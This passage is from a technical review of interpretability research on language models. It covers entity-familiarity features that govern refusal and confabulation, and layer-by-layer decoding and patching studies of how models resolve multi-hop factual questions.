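Lindsey and colleagues built on work by Ferrando and colleagues, who had found related features by comparing thousands of names. Ferrando and colleagues took 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and asked the base versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B for attributes of each. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest. The researchers acknowledge that these labels are imperfect, because a model can guess an attribute correctly or fail on the particular ones they chose.

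They then ran sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at the last token of each name. For every feature $j$ they computed how much more often it was active on known names than on unknown ones:

$$s_j = f_j^{\text{known}} - f_j^{\text{unknown}}$$

where $f_j$ is the fraction of names on which the feature is active. For features that detect unknown names, the sign is reversed. To find general features, they took each feature's lowest score across the four types of entity and picked the feature whose lowest score was highest. A feature that scores 0.9 on players but 0.1 on songs would lose to one that scores 0.5 on everything. They also excluded any feature active on more than 2% of random text tokens.

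This procedure gave one known-entity feature and one unknown-entity feature per model. In Gemma 2 2B, the known-entity feature responds to "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", while the unknown-entity feature responds to "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". Separation between known and unknown entities in that model improves with depth up to about layer 9 and then levels off. The pattern also held in Llama 3.1 8B.

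As a check, the researchers used 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. If the features track what a model has learned, most of these titles should register as unknown.

| Share of the new titles on which | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| the unknown-entity feature is active | 53% | 55% | 76% |
| the known-entity feature is active | 6% | 22% | 13.4% |

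Some titles may have appeared in the training data anyway, for example because they consist of common phrases.

The predictability of the text is a simpler explanation than entity recognition, but it does not fully account for the features' activity. "Yellow" does make "Submarine" easier to predict than "Turquoise" does. However, when Ferrando and colleagues compared the features' activity with the probability that the model had assigned to each token across a large body of text, the correlations ranged only from about 0 to 0.067.

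### Steering familiarity

Ferrando and colleagues next tested whether these features influence a chat model's decision to decline. They added a multiple of the feature's direction $d_j$ to the residual stream, from the last token of the name to the end of the instruction:

$$x^{\text{new}} = x + \alpha\, d_j$$

They set $\alpha$ between 400 and 550, about twice the length of the residual stream vector in those layers. Increasing the unknown-entity feature made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities. Removing that feature's direction from every matrix that writes to the residual stream greatly reduced refusals. Increasing the known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it led the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player. The effects were weaker in the 9B model, and in Llama increasing the known-entity feature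 did not reduce refusals.

These features came from the base model, which was not trained to decline questions. Ferrando and colleagues take this as evidence that fine-tuning reuses an existing familiarity signal. This interpretation fits the Haiku circuit, in which fine-tuning would have connected that signal to the apology.

The effect of steering does not increase steadily with its strength. When asked where the player Leo Barnhorst was born, the unsteered model answers Berlin. At $\alpha = 200$ to 400 it declines to answer, at 500 it describes him as a professional soccer player, and at 600 it declines again. At still higher values, most replies misspell his name or are incoherent.

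The features also affect retrieval. The two heads that extract attributes attend more to a known name than to an unknown one. Steering with the unknown-entity feature reduced that attention even for known names, and steering with the known-entity feature increased it for unknown ones. Ferrando and colleagues compared these changes with the effects of ten random features in each model. Known-entity steering increased attention more than all ten random features in both Gemma models and more than seven in Llama. Unknown-entity steering reduced attention more than nine of the random features in Gemma 2 2B and all ten in Llama, but only one in Gemma 2 9B.

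The work on Haiku could not have shown such an effect, because both the graphs and the interventions keep attention patterns frozen. When Lindsey and colleagues activated unfamiliar-name features on the Jordan question, the model's attention to "Jordan" could not drop, so Jordan's attributes still reached the end of the prompt. This may be one reason the model still answered, though they did not test this explanation.

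*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) measured how refusal changes as a model is pushed more strongly along a familiarity direction, using prompts in Polish and other languages. Pushing in one direction raised the refusal rate from 0.238 to 1. Pushing unknown and invented entities towards "familiar" lowered it from 0.726 to 0. Random directions of the same length never produced a Polish refusal at any strength and mostly destroyed the output, so disturbing the model does not by itself explain the effect.

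A direction can also detect unknown entities without making refusal more likely. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) found a direction in layer 25 that perfectly separates invented entities from real ones but makes words that begin a refusal less likely. Asked for the capital of the invented country Norlandia, the model gives about 99% probability to "Nor", the start of the country's name. Removing the direction hardly changes this, so the network contains the information that the country is unfamiliar, but its choice of the next word does not depend on it.

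### Effects at ordinary strength

In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) tested whether Gemma 2 2B normally uses Ferrando and colleagues' two features. They first reproduced the original result. With $\alpha = 400$, the model declined 79% of unknown-entity questions, up from 33%.

They then changed the unknown-entity feature at only the last token of the name. Setting it near the top of its range on ordinary text raised refusals by 1.5 percentage points (95% interval −1.2 to 4.2). Setting it to the value that the published steering reaches, which is higher than any they saw without intervention, raised refusals by 12 points. The published steering also changes all the later tokens of the prompt, and it raised refusals by 46 points. Much of its effect may come from those later tokens rather than the name, although the two tests used different questions.

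Che and Li also swapped values between matched questions, one about a known entity and one about an unknown entity. "Installation" gives the known-entity question the value from the unknown-entity question and measures how many more refusals result. "Removal" does the opposite. Both results are fractions of the natural difference $\Delta$ between the refusal rates of the two kinds of question:

$$\rho_{\text{install}} = \frac{\text{rise in refusals for known entities}}{\Delta}, \qquad \rho_{\text{remove}} = \frac{\text{fall in refusals for unknown entities}}{\Delta}$$

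In Gemma, $\Delta$ was 27.7 percentage points. Installing the value of the unknown-entity feature transferred 12% of this, or about 3 points. Besides the two published features, the study tested a direction equal to the average state for unknown entities minus the average for known ones.

| Signal exchanged | Model | Installation | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity feature | Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 |
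| Known-entity feature | Gemma 2 2B | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Average-difference direction | Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Average-difference direction | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 |

Neither of the two published features had an effect clearly different from zero. The average-difference directions did better, so the models do seem to have a usable familiarity signal, apparently spread over more of the state than a single feature captures. In Llama, adding the signal at the name is almost enough to cause refusals, but removing it there has little effect. This suggests redundancy, perhaps because other positions or components carry the signal too.

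The same tests can give strong results when a feature set is responsible for the behaviour. In a small model, Che and Li applied them to 147 features that represent whether a subject is singular or plural. Installing the features accounted for about 95% of the model's preference for the matching verb form, and so did removing them.

A further test of retrieval compared common and rare names for the same entity. Gemma answers more accurately about a video game when it is called "Battlefield Play4Free" than when it is called "BFP4F". Across 500 such pairs, using the common name raised accuracy by 11.2 percentage points. Copying the whole state at the last token of the common name into the prompt with the rare name recovered 10.6 points of this gain, while copying only the known-entity feature changed accuracy by −0.2 points. The information the model needs to answer is therefore in the state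 at the name, but not in this feature. The feature's effect on attention under strong steering may matter little in ordinary use.

### Boosting a known name in English and Arabic

An experiment on the base version of Gemma 2 2B shows how easily the two kinds of recognition can be confused. The model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball" with 72.8% probability. For Michael Batkin, its top answer is golf, at 12.1%, and basketball gets 3.4%. The Jordan prompt activated 4,697 transcoder features that the Batkin prompt did not. Adding these features to the Batkin prompt at twice their normal strength made basketball the top answer, at 12.5%. At five times their normal strength, the probability of basketball fell to 1.6%.

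In the Arabic version of the Batkin prompt, adding the corresponding features worked over a narrower range of strengths. At normal strength, they raised the probability of the model's top answer, the word for "ball", from 18.7% to 28%. At twice normal strength, the probability fell to 5.2%, and at three times, the model produced words from other languages, such as the German "gegen". This narrower range isn't a property of Arabic in general, since Arabic features still worked at twice normal strength for the Eiffel Tower. There they promoted the answer Dubai, because the model wrongly places the tower in Dubai when asked in Arabic.

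These experiments mostly transfer the attributes the model has retrieved about an entity, rather than a signal that the entity is familiar. Some of the features that are active for Jordan but not for Batkin represent basketball, so adding them supplies the answer directly. A base model also doesn't decline to answer by default, so the added features have no such default to suppress. The Dubai result shows the distinction more clearly, because the added features favour whatever the model associates with the name, whether or not it is correct.

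The experiment's control tests give little support to the idea of a small, shared familiarity circuit. Removing the 4,697 Jordan features cut the probability of "basketball" from 72.8% to 42.3%, but removing as many random features had a similar effect. Another 106 features were active for Michael Jordan, Barack Obama and Albert Einstein but for none of the invented people. Removing them had less effect than removing random features. The model never declines to answer in these tests, so the results do not rule out a role for such features in chat.

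### Familiar names with missing facts

A model can recognise a name without knowing the fact it needs. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep-learning researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. When they asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher in their own group, the model replied that it could not confidently name one.

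The Batson case works much like the Batkin one. "Can't answer" features promote the apology, and they receive input from the chat default and two features for unknown names. None of the known-answer features from the Jordan question is active. When the researchers activated those features, the "can't answer" features weakened and the model invented a paper.

For Karpathy, several of the known-entity and known-answer features are active, though less so than for Jordan, and they suppress the "can't answer" features. When the researchers strongly suppressed these known-entity and known-answer features, the "can't answer" features became more active and the model eventually declined. In the formula above, the name alone contributes enough to $k$ to turn the default off, even though the model has no paper to name. Once the default is off, a famous title from the right field is a plausible guess.

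This is one example, and reversing it took a strong intervention. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) reports many failures of the same general kind on a larger set of questions. The set includes 153 questions about obscure facts that were probably in the training data, such as who won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony. Qwen3-1.7B, a small open chat model, failed on about two thirds of these and never declined to answer. All 147 of its refusals were on questions about events after its training data ended.

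Kazei interprets this as the reverse of Haiku's default. Qwen attempts an answer unless something, apparently a recent date, triggers a refusal. No feature in the sparse autoencoder marks the wrong answers as a group. Llama 3.2 3B is closer to Haiku, because it declined 97.5% of the questions about recent events that it did not answer correctly. The default therefore varies between models, probably because their developers fine-tuned them differently, and the circuit in Haiku may not be typical.

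Training a model to decline in cases like Karpathy's is hard, because a general signal for unfamiliarity is of little use when the subject is familiar. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) divides wrong answers into two types. In one, the model's internal states look much the same from question to question. In the other, the states are specific to the subject, as they plausibly would be for a guess about Karpathy based on what the model knows of him. A model trained to decline on 1,000 examples of the uniform type declined on only 28% of the subject-specific type. Training on 1,000 subject-specific examples raised this to just 33% on new examples of that type.

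In Gemma 2B, an older chat model, Ferrando and colleagues found a feature that may signal that the model lacks a fact. They searched at a token after the question, where the model can combine information from the whole question, rather than at the name. In ordinary text, the feature responds to phrases about unknown or undisclosed information. It was more active before wrong answers than before right ones, and separated them moderately well, with a score of 73.2 where guessing gives 50 and perfect separation gives 100. The model answered every question in this comparison, so the feature's activity was not enough to make it decline.

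### A gate beside the chain

The "can't answer" features in Haiku act as a gate that controls whether the model gives an answer but does not help compute it. They compete with the features that promote an answer, and suppressing them lets the model answer whether or not it has retrieved anything useful. They are not a stage in the staged-operator account because they return no entity.

Kazei's experiments on Qwen test this idea more directly. He found a direction late in the network that separates refusals from wrong answers, and pushed the state along it once, just before the model produced its first word. Pushes away from refusal were 0.3 times the state's average length and pushes towards it were 0.9 times, so both were smaller than those in Ferrando and colleagues' experiments. Each row of the table gives results for 30 questions.

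| Original reply | After a push away from refusal | After a push towards refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100% correct | 57% correct, 30% wrong |
| Wrong | 0% refusals | 30% refusals |
| Refusal | 53% wrong | 100% refusals |

Pushing the model's internal state away from refusal left all correct answers correct but turned many refusals into wrong answers, so the refusals had not been suppressing answers the model could have given correctly. Pushing it towards refusal made 97% of the originally wrong replies open with words typical of a refusal, such as "As of", but only 30% became refusals. Forcing the model to begin with those words, without changing its internal state, produced refusals at about the same rate. The direction therefore seems to control how the reply opens, and the rest follows from how the model continues its own text.

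The separation isn't perfect, since some correct answers became wrong after the push towards refusal, perhaps because an unusual opening leads the model into a different answer. Ferrando and colleagues' attention results could also mean that familiarity affects retrieval, by making the model draw less on unfamiliar names. If that happens when the familiarity signal is at its ordinary strength, familiarity would influence a hop as well as whether the model answers. Che and Li copied the known-entity feature without improving accuracy, which is evidence against a large effect of this kind, at least for that feature.

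On present evidence, "gate" is the better description. The gate may therefore close for reasons other than a failed hop, so a refusal to answer a multi-hop question is weak evidence that a hop failed. The Dallas experiments mostly avoid this problem. They used a plain-text prompt rather than a chat question, so the chat default that activates Haiku's "can't answer" features should have been largely absent.

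### A famous first entity and a missing second fact

This gate could lead a model to invent answers to multi-hop questions in chat. A user might ask for the current mayor of the town where a famous singer was born, and the model may know the singer and the town but not the mayor. If the singer's name is enough to suppress the "can't answer" features, the model should invent a mayor, as it invented a paper for Karpathy. The added hop could make this more likely, because the prompt never names the town whose mayor the model doesn't know.

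The refusal experiments by Lindsey and colleagues and by Ferrando and colleagues use one-hop questions, so they don't test this case or show whether a bridge entity can control refusal. Ferrando and colleagues found their familiarity features at the last token of a written name, and an unstated town has no such token. The town might still activate known-entity features, much as "Texas" features become active when the word is absent. A feature like the one Ferrando and colleagues found after the question might also activate when the model doesn't know who the mayor is.

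Researchers could test this by varying the first entity while keeping the bridge entity and the second relation the same. For example, they could ask who is mayor of the town where a famous person was born, then ask the same about a much less famous person born there, after confirming that the model can give both birthplaces but not the mayor. If it invents a mayor for the famous person and declines for the other, the person's name influences the gate without going through the town. If it declines both times, the gate must respond to something later in the chain, such as the missing fact. If it invents a mayor both times, the familiar town may be enough to open the gate, or each person's name may be. Repeating the question with an obscure town would help separate these explanations.

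## Decoding and patching studies of where each hop happens

The staged-operator account's second prediction is that a model resolves the hops in order, so Texas becomes readable at a lower layer than Austin. Decoding studies test this more directly than the attribution graphs of Haiku and Llama, which provide little evidence on it. In these studies, researchers read a model's internal states layer by layer over hundreds of questions and record where each entity first appears. The results depend on the reading tool, and a readable entity may not contribute to the answer.

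### The logit lens

The simplest tool is the logit lens. After its last layer, a model normalises the final vector and multiplies it by a matrix $W_U$ to obtain a score for every token. The logit lens applies the same step to the vector $x^l$ at an earlier layer:

$$\tilde{p}^{\,l} = \text{softmax}\left(W_U\, \text{LayerNorm}(x^{l})\right)$$

The logit lens decodes an intermediate layer as if the remaining layers added nothing. If "Texas" has a high probability at layer 20, the vector is already close to one from which the model would output "Texas". A low probability is harder to interpret, because the model may represent Texas in a form that later layers have not yet converted into an output. The lens also decodes only one token at a time, so for Stevie Wonder it can detect only the first token of the name.

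Yang and colleagues used the logit lens in the LLaMA-2 experiments described earlier. Their signal for Stevie Wonder was the log-probability of that first token, read at the end of the phrase "the singer of 'Superstition'". To test the second hop, they considered a small shift of the vector in the direction that raises this signal fastest,

$$\hat{x}^{\,l}(\alpha) = x^{l} + \alpha\, \nabla_{x^{l}}\, \text{signal}(x^{l})$$

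and computed whether the model's output would move towards its output for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". At the best layer, the success rate for the first hop rose from 71% in the model with 7 billion parameters to 78% in the one with 70 billion. The rate for the second hop went from 64% to 61%. Larger models therefore seem better at identifying the bridge entity, but not at using it.

These results are weak evidence about the order of the hops, because each test covers one layer at a time and none measures when the answer appears. They do illustrate that an entity can be readable where the model can't use it for the next hop. In the smallest model, the first-hop rate peaked at layer 31, the last layer. The last layer's output at the word "Superstition" affects only the model's prediction of the next word, and no later position can draw on it. The signal for Stevie Wonder was therefore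 most reliable where it could no longer help the model name his mother.

### Patchscopes

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, chose a tool called Patchscopes, which uses the model's own text generation to read a state. It works in three steps:

1. Run the question through the model and save the vector at one token and one layer.
2. Run a second prompt, which lists names with short descriptions (Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio, Samsung) and ends with the placeholder "x".
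3. At some layer, replace the vector for "x" with the saved one, and let the model continue writing.

If the saved vector encodes Texas, the continuation should follow the pattern and describe Texas. Patchscopes can return whole names and decode early layers where the logit lens usually yields nothing.

The test is lenient. Biran and colleagues inserted each saved vector at every layer of the second prompt, generated three continuations each time, and counted the entity as present if any continuation named it. A 32-layer model gives 96 continuations per saved vector, so a common name has many chances to appear by accident.

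The saved vector also passes through more layers after insertion. A vector from layer 5 inserted at layer 1 of the second prompt gets processing it had not yet had in the question, so the model may complete a hop while decoding it. A positive result therefore shows that the model can get from this state to Texas, but it is less certain that the state already represented Texas.

### The order of entities in two-hop questions

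Biran and colleagues built 82,020 two-hop questions from Wikidata. In one, "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. To exclude shortcuts, they dropped any question that a model still answered correctly without the song ("The spouse of the performer is") or without the first relation ("The spouse of Imagine is"). From the rest, they sampled 172 to 656 questions per model where the model got both the full question and the first hop right.

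The table gives the average layer at which Patchscopes first found each entity in these questions. The "subject token" is the last token of the name in the question, here "Imagine".

| Model | Layers | Bridge at subject token | Bridge at final token | Answer at final token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 15.3 | 16.2 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 18.2 | 16.9 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 14.3 | 13.5 |
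| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 35.2 | 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 11.4 | 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 12.2 | 13.5 |

In all six models, the bridge entity appears at the subject token before the answer appears at the final token. The staged-operator account predicts this order, and Biran and colleagues take it as evidence for a sequential route.

The results at the final token fit the account less well. In three of the LLaMA models, the answer becomes readable there before the bridge entity does. In Yao and colleagues' version of the account, the bridge entity reaches the final token before the second hop, so it should be readable first. The model might still take two steps but apply the second relation while attention is moving information from the subject token. The bridge entity, such as John Lennon, would then never need to be present at the final token as a separate entity.

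The averages also cover only the questions in which Patchscopes found the entity. It found the bridge entity at the subject token in 46% to 75% of correctly answered questions and the answer at the final token in 71% to 86%. The two averages therefore cover partly different sets of questions, and the model may have reached the answer another way in some of the questions where Patchscopes found no bridge entity.

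Biran and colleagues tested whether information travels between the two positions by preventing the final token from attending to the subject token across seven layers at a time. They also used two decoding methods. In 78% to 97% of correctly answered questions, at least one of the three methods detected relevant information passing to the final token, mostly in the middle layers. If blocking attention changes the answer, the final token must need something from the subject token, but this could include information about the song as well as about John Lennon.

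An answer also becomes readable many layers before the prediction is settled. In LLaMA 2 13B, Patchscopes found the answer at layer 16.9 on average. Biran and colleagues also looked for the first MLP layer whose own output favoured the predicted token above all others, and found one in 68.5% of the questions, at an average depth of 33.1 out of 40 layers. The answer that first becomes readable may therefore be only a candidate that later layers could strengthen or discard.

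### Back-patching

*Hopping Too Late* suggests that models may fail on questions such as the Dostoyevsky one because they identify the bridge entity too late, after the computation has passed the layers that store the second fact. Biran and colleagues collected questions for which each model knew both facts separately but failed to combine them. In four of the six models, the bridge entity appeared in a later layer on average in these failures than in the successes. The difference was largest in LLaMA 3 8B, where the average layer was 11.9 for failures and 8.9 for successes.

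Back-patching tests this explanation. It saves the vector at one position in a higher layer, reruns the question, and puts the saved vector into the same position at a lower layer. If John Lennon becomes readable at layer 15, moving that vector to layer 6 gives the model nine more layers to retrieve his spouse's name. At least one pair of layers produced the correct answer for 32% to 66% of the failed questions, depending on the model and the position.

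This figure is an upper limit on what back-patching can repair, because the researchers chose the best pair after seeing the answers. A 32-layer model has 496 possible pairs. If each attempt had an independent 0.1% chance of producing the correct answer, at least one attempt would succeed on 39% of questions. Real attempts on the same question are far from independent, so this only illustrates how much the number of attempts can matter. By the same standard, back-patching also left 100% of originally correct answers correct, but that requires only one harmless pair per question.

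The pattern of successful layer pairs is better evidence than the success rate. In LLaMA 2 13B, back-patching at the final token worked mostly when it moved a vector from a high layer to a low one. This is expected if the model had too few layers left for the second hop, but there is no obvious reason random disturbances would work best in this arrangement.

Liu and colleagues, who reject the staged-operator account, suggest instead that back-patching helps because it strengthens the recall of later entities in shallow layers, which makes the answer easier to select. Under both explanations, moving a late state to an early layer should help. To tell them apart, researchers could check whether successful back-patches depend on the bridge entity, for example by removing the direction for John Lennon from the saved vector before patching.

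### Three bands of layers in GPT-2 Large

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, measured which layers matter without decoding any entities, using 100 two-hop questions in GPT-2 Large, an older 36-layer model. They attributed the answer to connections between whole components, such as an attention head and an MLP layer, instead of to features.

Each question comes in a clean and a corrupted version. For example, one asks for the head of state of Fernando Santos's country, and the other for that of Lionel Messi's. The score of a connection $e$ is the difference between its values in the two versions, multiplied by an average gradient:

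$$\phi(e) \approx \left(x_e^{\text{clean}} - x_e^{\text{corrupt}}\right) \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}\left(x(k/m)\right)}{\partial x_e}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the quantity that the attribution explains, and $x(k/m)$ is a point on the straight line from the corrupted input to the clean one. The gradient at a single point can be close to zero even for an important component that is already fully active. Averaging the gradient over several points, five in this study, reduces this problem.

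High scores fell into three bands:

- In layers 0–10, MLP layers dominate. Zhao and colleagues connect this band with retrieving the first fact.
- In layers 17–22, there is a second cluster of MLP layers, which they say may reflect the combining of facts.
- In layers 29–35, both attention heads and MLP layers score highly, which they interpret as further routing and processing.

A model that applied one relation after another could produce this pattern, but the scores measure only importance. They don't show that the first band produces Portugal or that the second turns Portugal into its head of state.

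A follow-up experiment by Zhao and colleagues comes closer to identifying the role of each attention head. They ran the model on a corrupted prompt, restored one head's output from the clean run, and measured how much of the correct preference returned. They measured this separately for two targets, the bridge entity and the final answer. Of the 720 heads, 54 restored at least 1% of the preference for either target. They counted a head as favouring one target if its effect on that target was more than twice its effect on the other.

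| Role | Heads | Median layer |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly restores the bridge entity | 14 | 23 |
| Restores both | 31 | not reported |
| Mainly restores the final answer | 9 | 31 |

The eight-layer difference is in the predicted direction and unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.016). But more than half of the heads contribute to both targets, and Zhao and colleagues describe the result as a shift in depth rather than a clean separation.

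How the study measured the first target, the bridge entity, also weakens the result. It used a one-hop prompt that asks for Santos's country, so the model had to output "Portugal". The heads that help a model give Portugal as an answer may differ from those that form it as an unstated step. The median layer, 23, is also above the middle band and far above the layers where Patchscopes finds bridge entities in models of similar depth, perhaps because these heads partly help output a country's name.

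### Layer-order inversion in longer questions

Most of the evidence that the hops happen in order comes from two-hop questions. Liu and colleagues applied Patchscopes to questions with two, three or four hops from MQuAKE, a public benchmark. They kept only questions for which the model correctly answered both the full question and each hop on its own. This left 1,214 questions for Llama 3 8B and 408 for GPT-J, an older 28-layer model, of which only 42 had four hops.

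The table compares the first bridge entity at the subject token with the answer at the last token. For each question, the filtered columns use only the 10% of Patchscopes outputs that most resembled the question.

| Model | Hops | First bridge | Answer | First bridge, filtered | Answer, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2 | 4.61 | 10.11 | 5.43 | 11.53 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 | 4.08 | 4.64 | 4.67 | 7.44 |
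| Llama 3 8B | 4 | 5.61 | 4.24 | 5.88 | 5.10 |
| GPT-J | 2 | 4.35 | 8.38 | 4.91 | 9.52 |
| GPT-J | 3 | 3.60 | 5.05 | 4.41 | 6.54 |
| GPT-J | 4 | 5.37 | 9.47 | 4.58 | 11.57 |

On four-hop questions in Llama 3, the answer can be decoded at an earlier layer than the first bridge entity. Liu and colleagues call this layer-order inversion, and it goes against the second prediction.

The averages support a narrower claim than the paper's title, *Layer-Order Inversion*, might suggest. The answer appears before the first bridge entity in only one of the six cases, four-hop questions in Llama 3. GPT-J's averages follow the predicted order at every length. Inversions are more common when the answer is compared with later bridge entities. On three-hop questions in Llama 3, for example, the answer appears at layer 4.64, but the second bridge entity does not appear at the subject token until layer 7.41.

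Individual questions tell a less tidy story than the averages. Liu and colleagues counted inversions in Llama 3 for questions in which Patchscopes found both the first bridge entity and the answer:

| Hops | Questions counted | Answer strictly earlier | Answer earlier or at the same layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 258 | 37.2% | 42.6% |
| 3 | 185 | 46.0% | 58.9% |
| 4 | 116 | 69.8% | 80.2% |

Even on two-hop questions, where the average order is as predicted, the answer came first in over a third of the cases. This share rises substantially with the number of hops, though the counts cover only 42% of the correctly answered two-hop questions and 42% of the four-hop ones.

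Some of the study's own results favour the view that hops happen in sequence. When Liu and colleagues filtered the outputs, later entities tended to appear at deeper layers of the subject token. They also compared the states at that token with states from the corresponding one-hop questions, and found that similarity gradually shifted from earlier hops to later ones. So the main conflict with the staged-operator account comes from the results at the last token.

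### Recall and extraction

Liu and colleagues explain the inversions with the rival account mentioned earlier, in which shallow layers recall broadly and deeper layers select from what was recalled. They call this recall and extraction. Shallow MLP layers recall entities at every token, and the last token can draw on the whole question, so candidate answers may appear there before the model has identified any bridge entity.

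They write the probability of the answer as a sum over possible routes. With the notation used here, and with the minor routes left unspecified, this becomes

$$P(e_k \mid x) \approx P(\pi_{\text{hop}} \mid x) \prod_{i=1}^{k} P(e_i \mid e_{i-1}, r_{i-1}) + P(\pi_{\text{direct}} \mid x)\, P(e_k \mid \pi_{\text{direct}}, x) + \text{other routes}$$

where $x$ is the question, $\pi_{\text{hop}}$ is the route through all the bridge entities and $\pi_{\text{direct}}$ is direct recall of the answer.

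Direct recall could matter more for longer chains, because each added hop gives the hop route another chance to fail. As an invented example, suppose the hop route has a weight of 0.8 and each hop succeeds with probability 0.7. Direct recall has a weight of 0.2 and is right half the time regardless of chain length, so it contributes 0.1. For two hops, the hop route contributes $0.8 \times 0.7^2 \approx 0.39$, and direct recall supplies about 20% of the total. For four hops, the hop route contributes $0.8 \times 0.7^4 \approx 0.19$, and direct recall's share rises to 34%.

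The staged-operator account corresponds to giving all the weight to the hop route. The recall-and-extraction account can fit almost any order of decoding by adjusting the weights, so it is hard to refute with decoding alone. It also claims that early recall at the last token influences the answer, and does so more in weaker models and on longer questions, which is easier to test.

### Noise and guesses from the wording

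An answer decoded from layer 4 might be an artefact. Patchscopes often produces unrelated text from shallow states, and if that text mentions common countries or cities, it will sometimes match the answer to a question about them by chance. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this problem and filtered the outputs because of it.

Filtering shrinks the four-hop inversion in Llama 3 but does not remove it. The answer precedes the first bridge entity by 1.37 layers without a filter, by 0.78 layers with the filter used in the table, and by 0.17 layers after removing the 90% of outputs across the whole dataset that least resemble their questions. Noise alone is also unlikely to explain why the answer came first in 70% of the four-hop cases. If the two entities appeared at unrelated layers with the same spread, each would come first about half the time.

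A guess from the wording is harder to rule out. If a question ends by asking for the official language of some country, a model can guess "English" before identifying the country. The filters keep outputs that resemble the question, so they would probably keep a guess based on its wording. Biran and colleagues removed questions that a model could answer without the subject, but *Layer-Order Inversion* doesn't describe a similar step. Requiring the model to recall each individual fact correctly doesn't exclude guesses either.

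*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) gives the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The answer is the United States, but a model could reach that answer through a shortcut, because Johansson is American, without identifying 1984 as her birth year.

Llama 3 may be guessing the answer to four-hop questions, given how early the answer appears. Patchscopes first finds the subject, the entity that the question names, at layer 4.37 of the subject's own token, and finds the answer at layer 4.24 of the last token. At that depth, the model has barely identified the subject, and the last token would still have to receive that information through attention. The early answer is therefore unlikely to result from four completed hops, and it may not depend on the subject at all.

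Researchers could check this by replacing the subject with another of the same type that leads to a different answer. If the original answer still appears at layer 4 of the last token, it comes from the rest of the question. The inversion would then show only that a plausible candidate is present early, and the model could still work through the hops to confirm or replace it.

### Whether the early answer affects the output

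To find out whether early recall has any influence, Liu and colleagues intervened on the same two models. They added random noise to the subject's embedding and recorded the resulting states. They then ran the undisturbed question and replaced the state at one token $i$ and layer $l$ with its noisy counterpart. The effect is the loss of probability for the correct answer:

$$\text{IE}(i, l) = P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{patch}}^{(i,l)}$$

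In GPT-J, replacing shallow states at the last few tokens had a larger effect than replacing those at the subject, and the effect grew with the number of hops. In Llama 3, replacing states at the last few tokens had a much weaker effect than replacing those at the subject. Liu and colleagues conclude that early recall acts like an intuition that biases the final choice, mainly in weaker models.

However, the decoding and intervention results are inconsistent with each other. Llama 3's four-hop averages are inverted, yet its early states at the last tokens have little effect on the answer. Those states have a strong effect in GPT-J, where the averages are in the predicted order. Llama 3's inversion, though the clearest, is therefore poor evidence that the model skips the bridge entities when it produces an answer.

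The intervention also cannot detect the effect of a guess that depends only on the rest of the question. It replaces a state with what that state would have been if the subject were noisy, and such a guess would be the same in both runs, even if it influenced the answer. The weak effect in Llama 3 is therefore consistent with an early guess from the wording, whether or not the model uses it. The strong effect in GPT-J means that information about the subject has already reached the last tokens in shallow layers. This might be a direct association between the subject and the answer, as Liu and colleagues propose, or information about the subject that higher layers still have to process hop by hop.

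### Depth and the number of hops

If each hop needs its own layers, a model should use more of its depth for longer chains. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, using models with up to 14 billion parameters. They used short family stories that require combining two to ten relations. For example, if Michael has a son John and John has a sister Elizabeth, then Elizabeth is Michael's daughter. The prompt contains all the facts, so the model has to combine them but doesn't have to recall them from memory.

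According to Curth and colleagues, earlier work by Csordás and colleagues (2025) found that the second half of a model's layers contributes much less to the residual stream than the first half. It also found no evidence that models use later layers to combine partial results, including on MQuAKE questions with different numbers of hops. Curth and colleagues point out that this study averaged its measurements over all the tokens of an answer, which could hide differences at the token where the computation happens. They limited their own test to one-token answers.

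The logit lens showed a difference between short and long chains only in some of the larger models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4-Reasoning, where the correct answer began to emerge several layers earlier for short chains. In most smaller models, it began to emerge at the same layer whatever the chain's length, and accuracy was poor.

They also changed one relation in a story, then restored the model's original internal state at a single token and layer to see where the model held the information at each depth. In longer stories, information about the changed relation generally left that relation's token at an earlier layer. It also tended to reach the final token earlier, though not in stories with more varied relations. Models seem to gather information over more layers when there is more to combine, but this isn't the same as giving each hop its own layers.

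Longer chains don't necessarily need proportionally more layers. A model could combine neighbouring relations in pairs, reducing "brother of a brother" to "brother" while combining another pair elsewhere in the story. Eight relations would then take three rounds instead of eight. This works less well for stored facts, because a model can't look up a state's capital before it knows which state, unless it has learned the compound relation.

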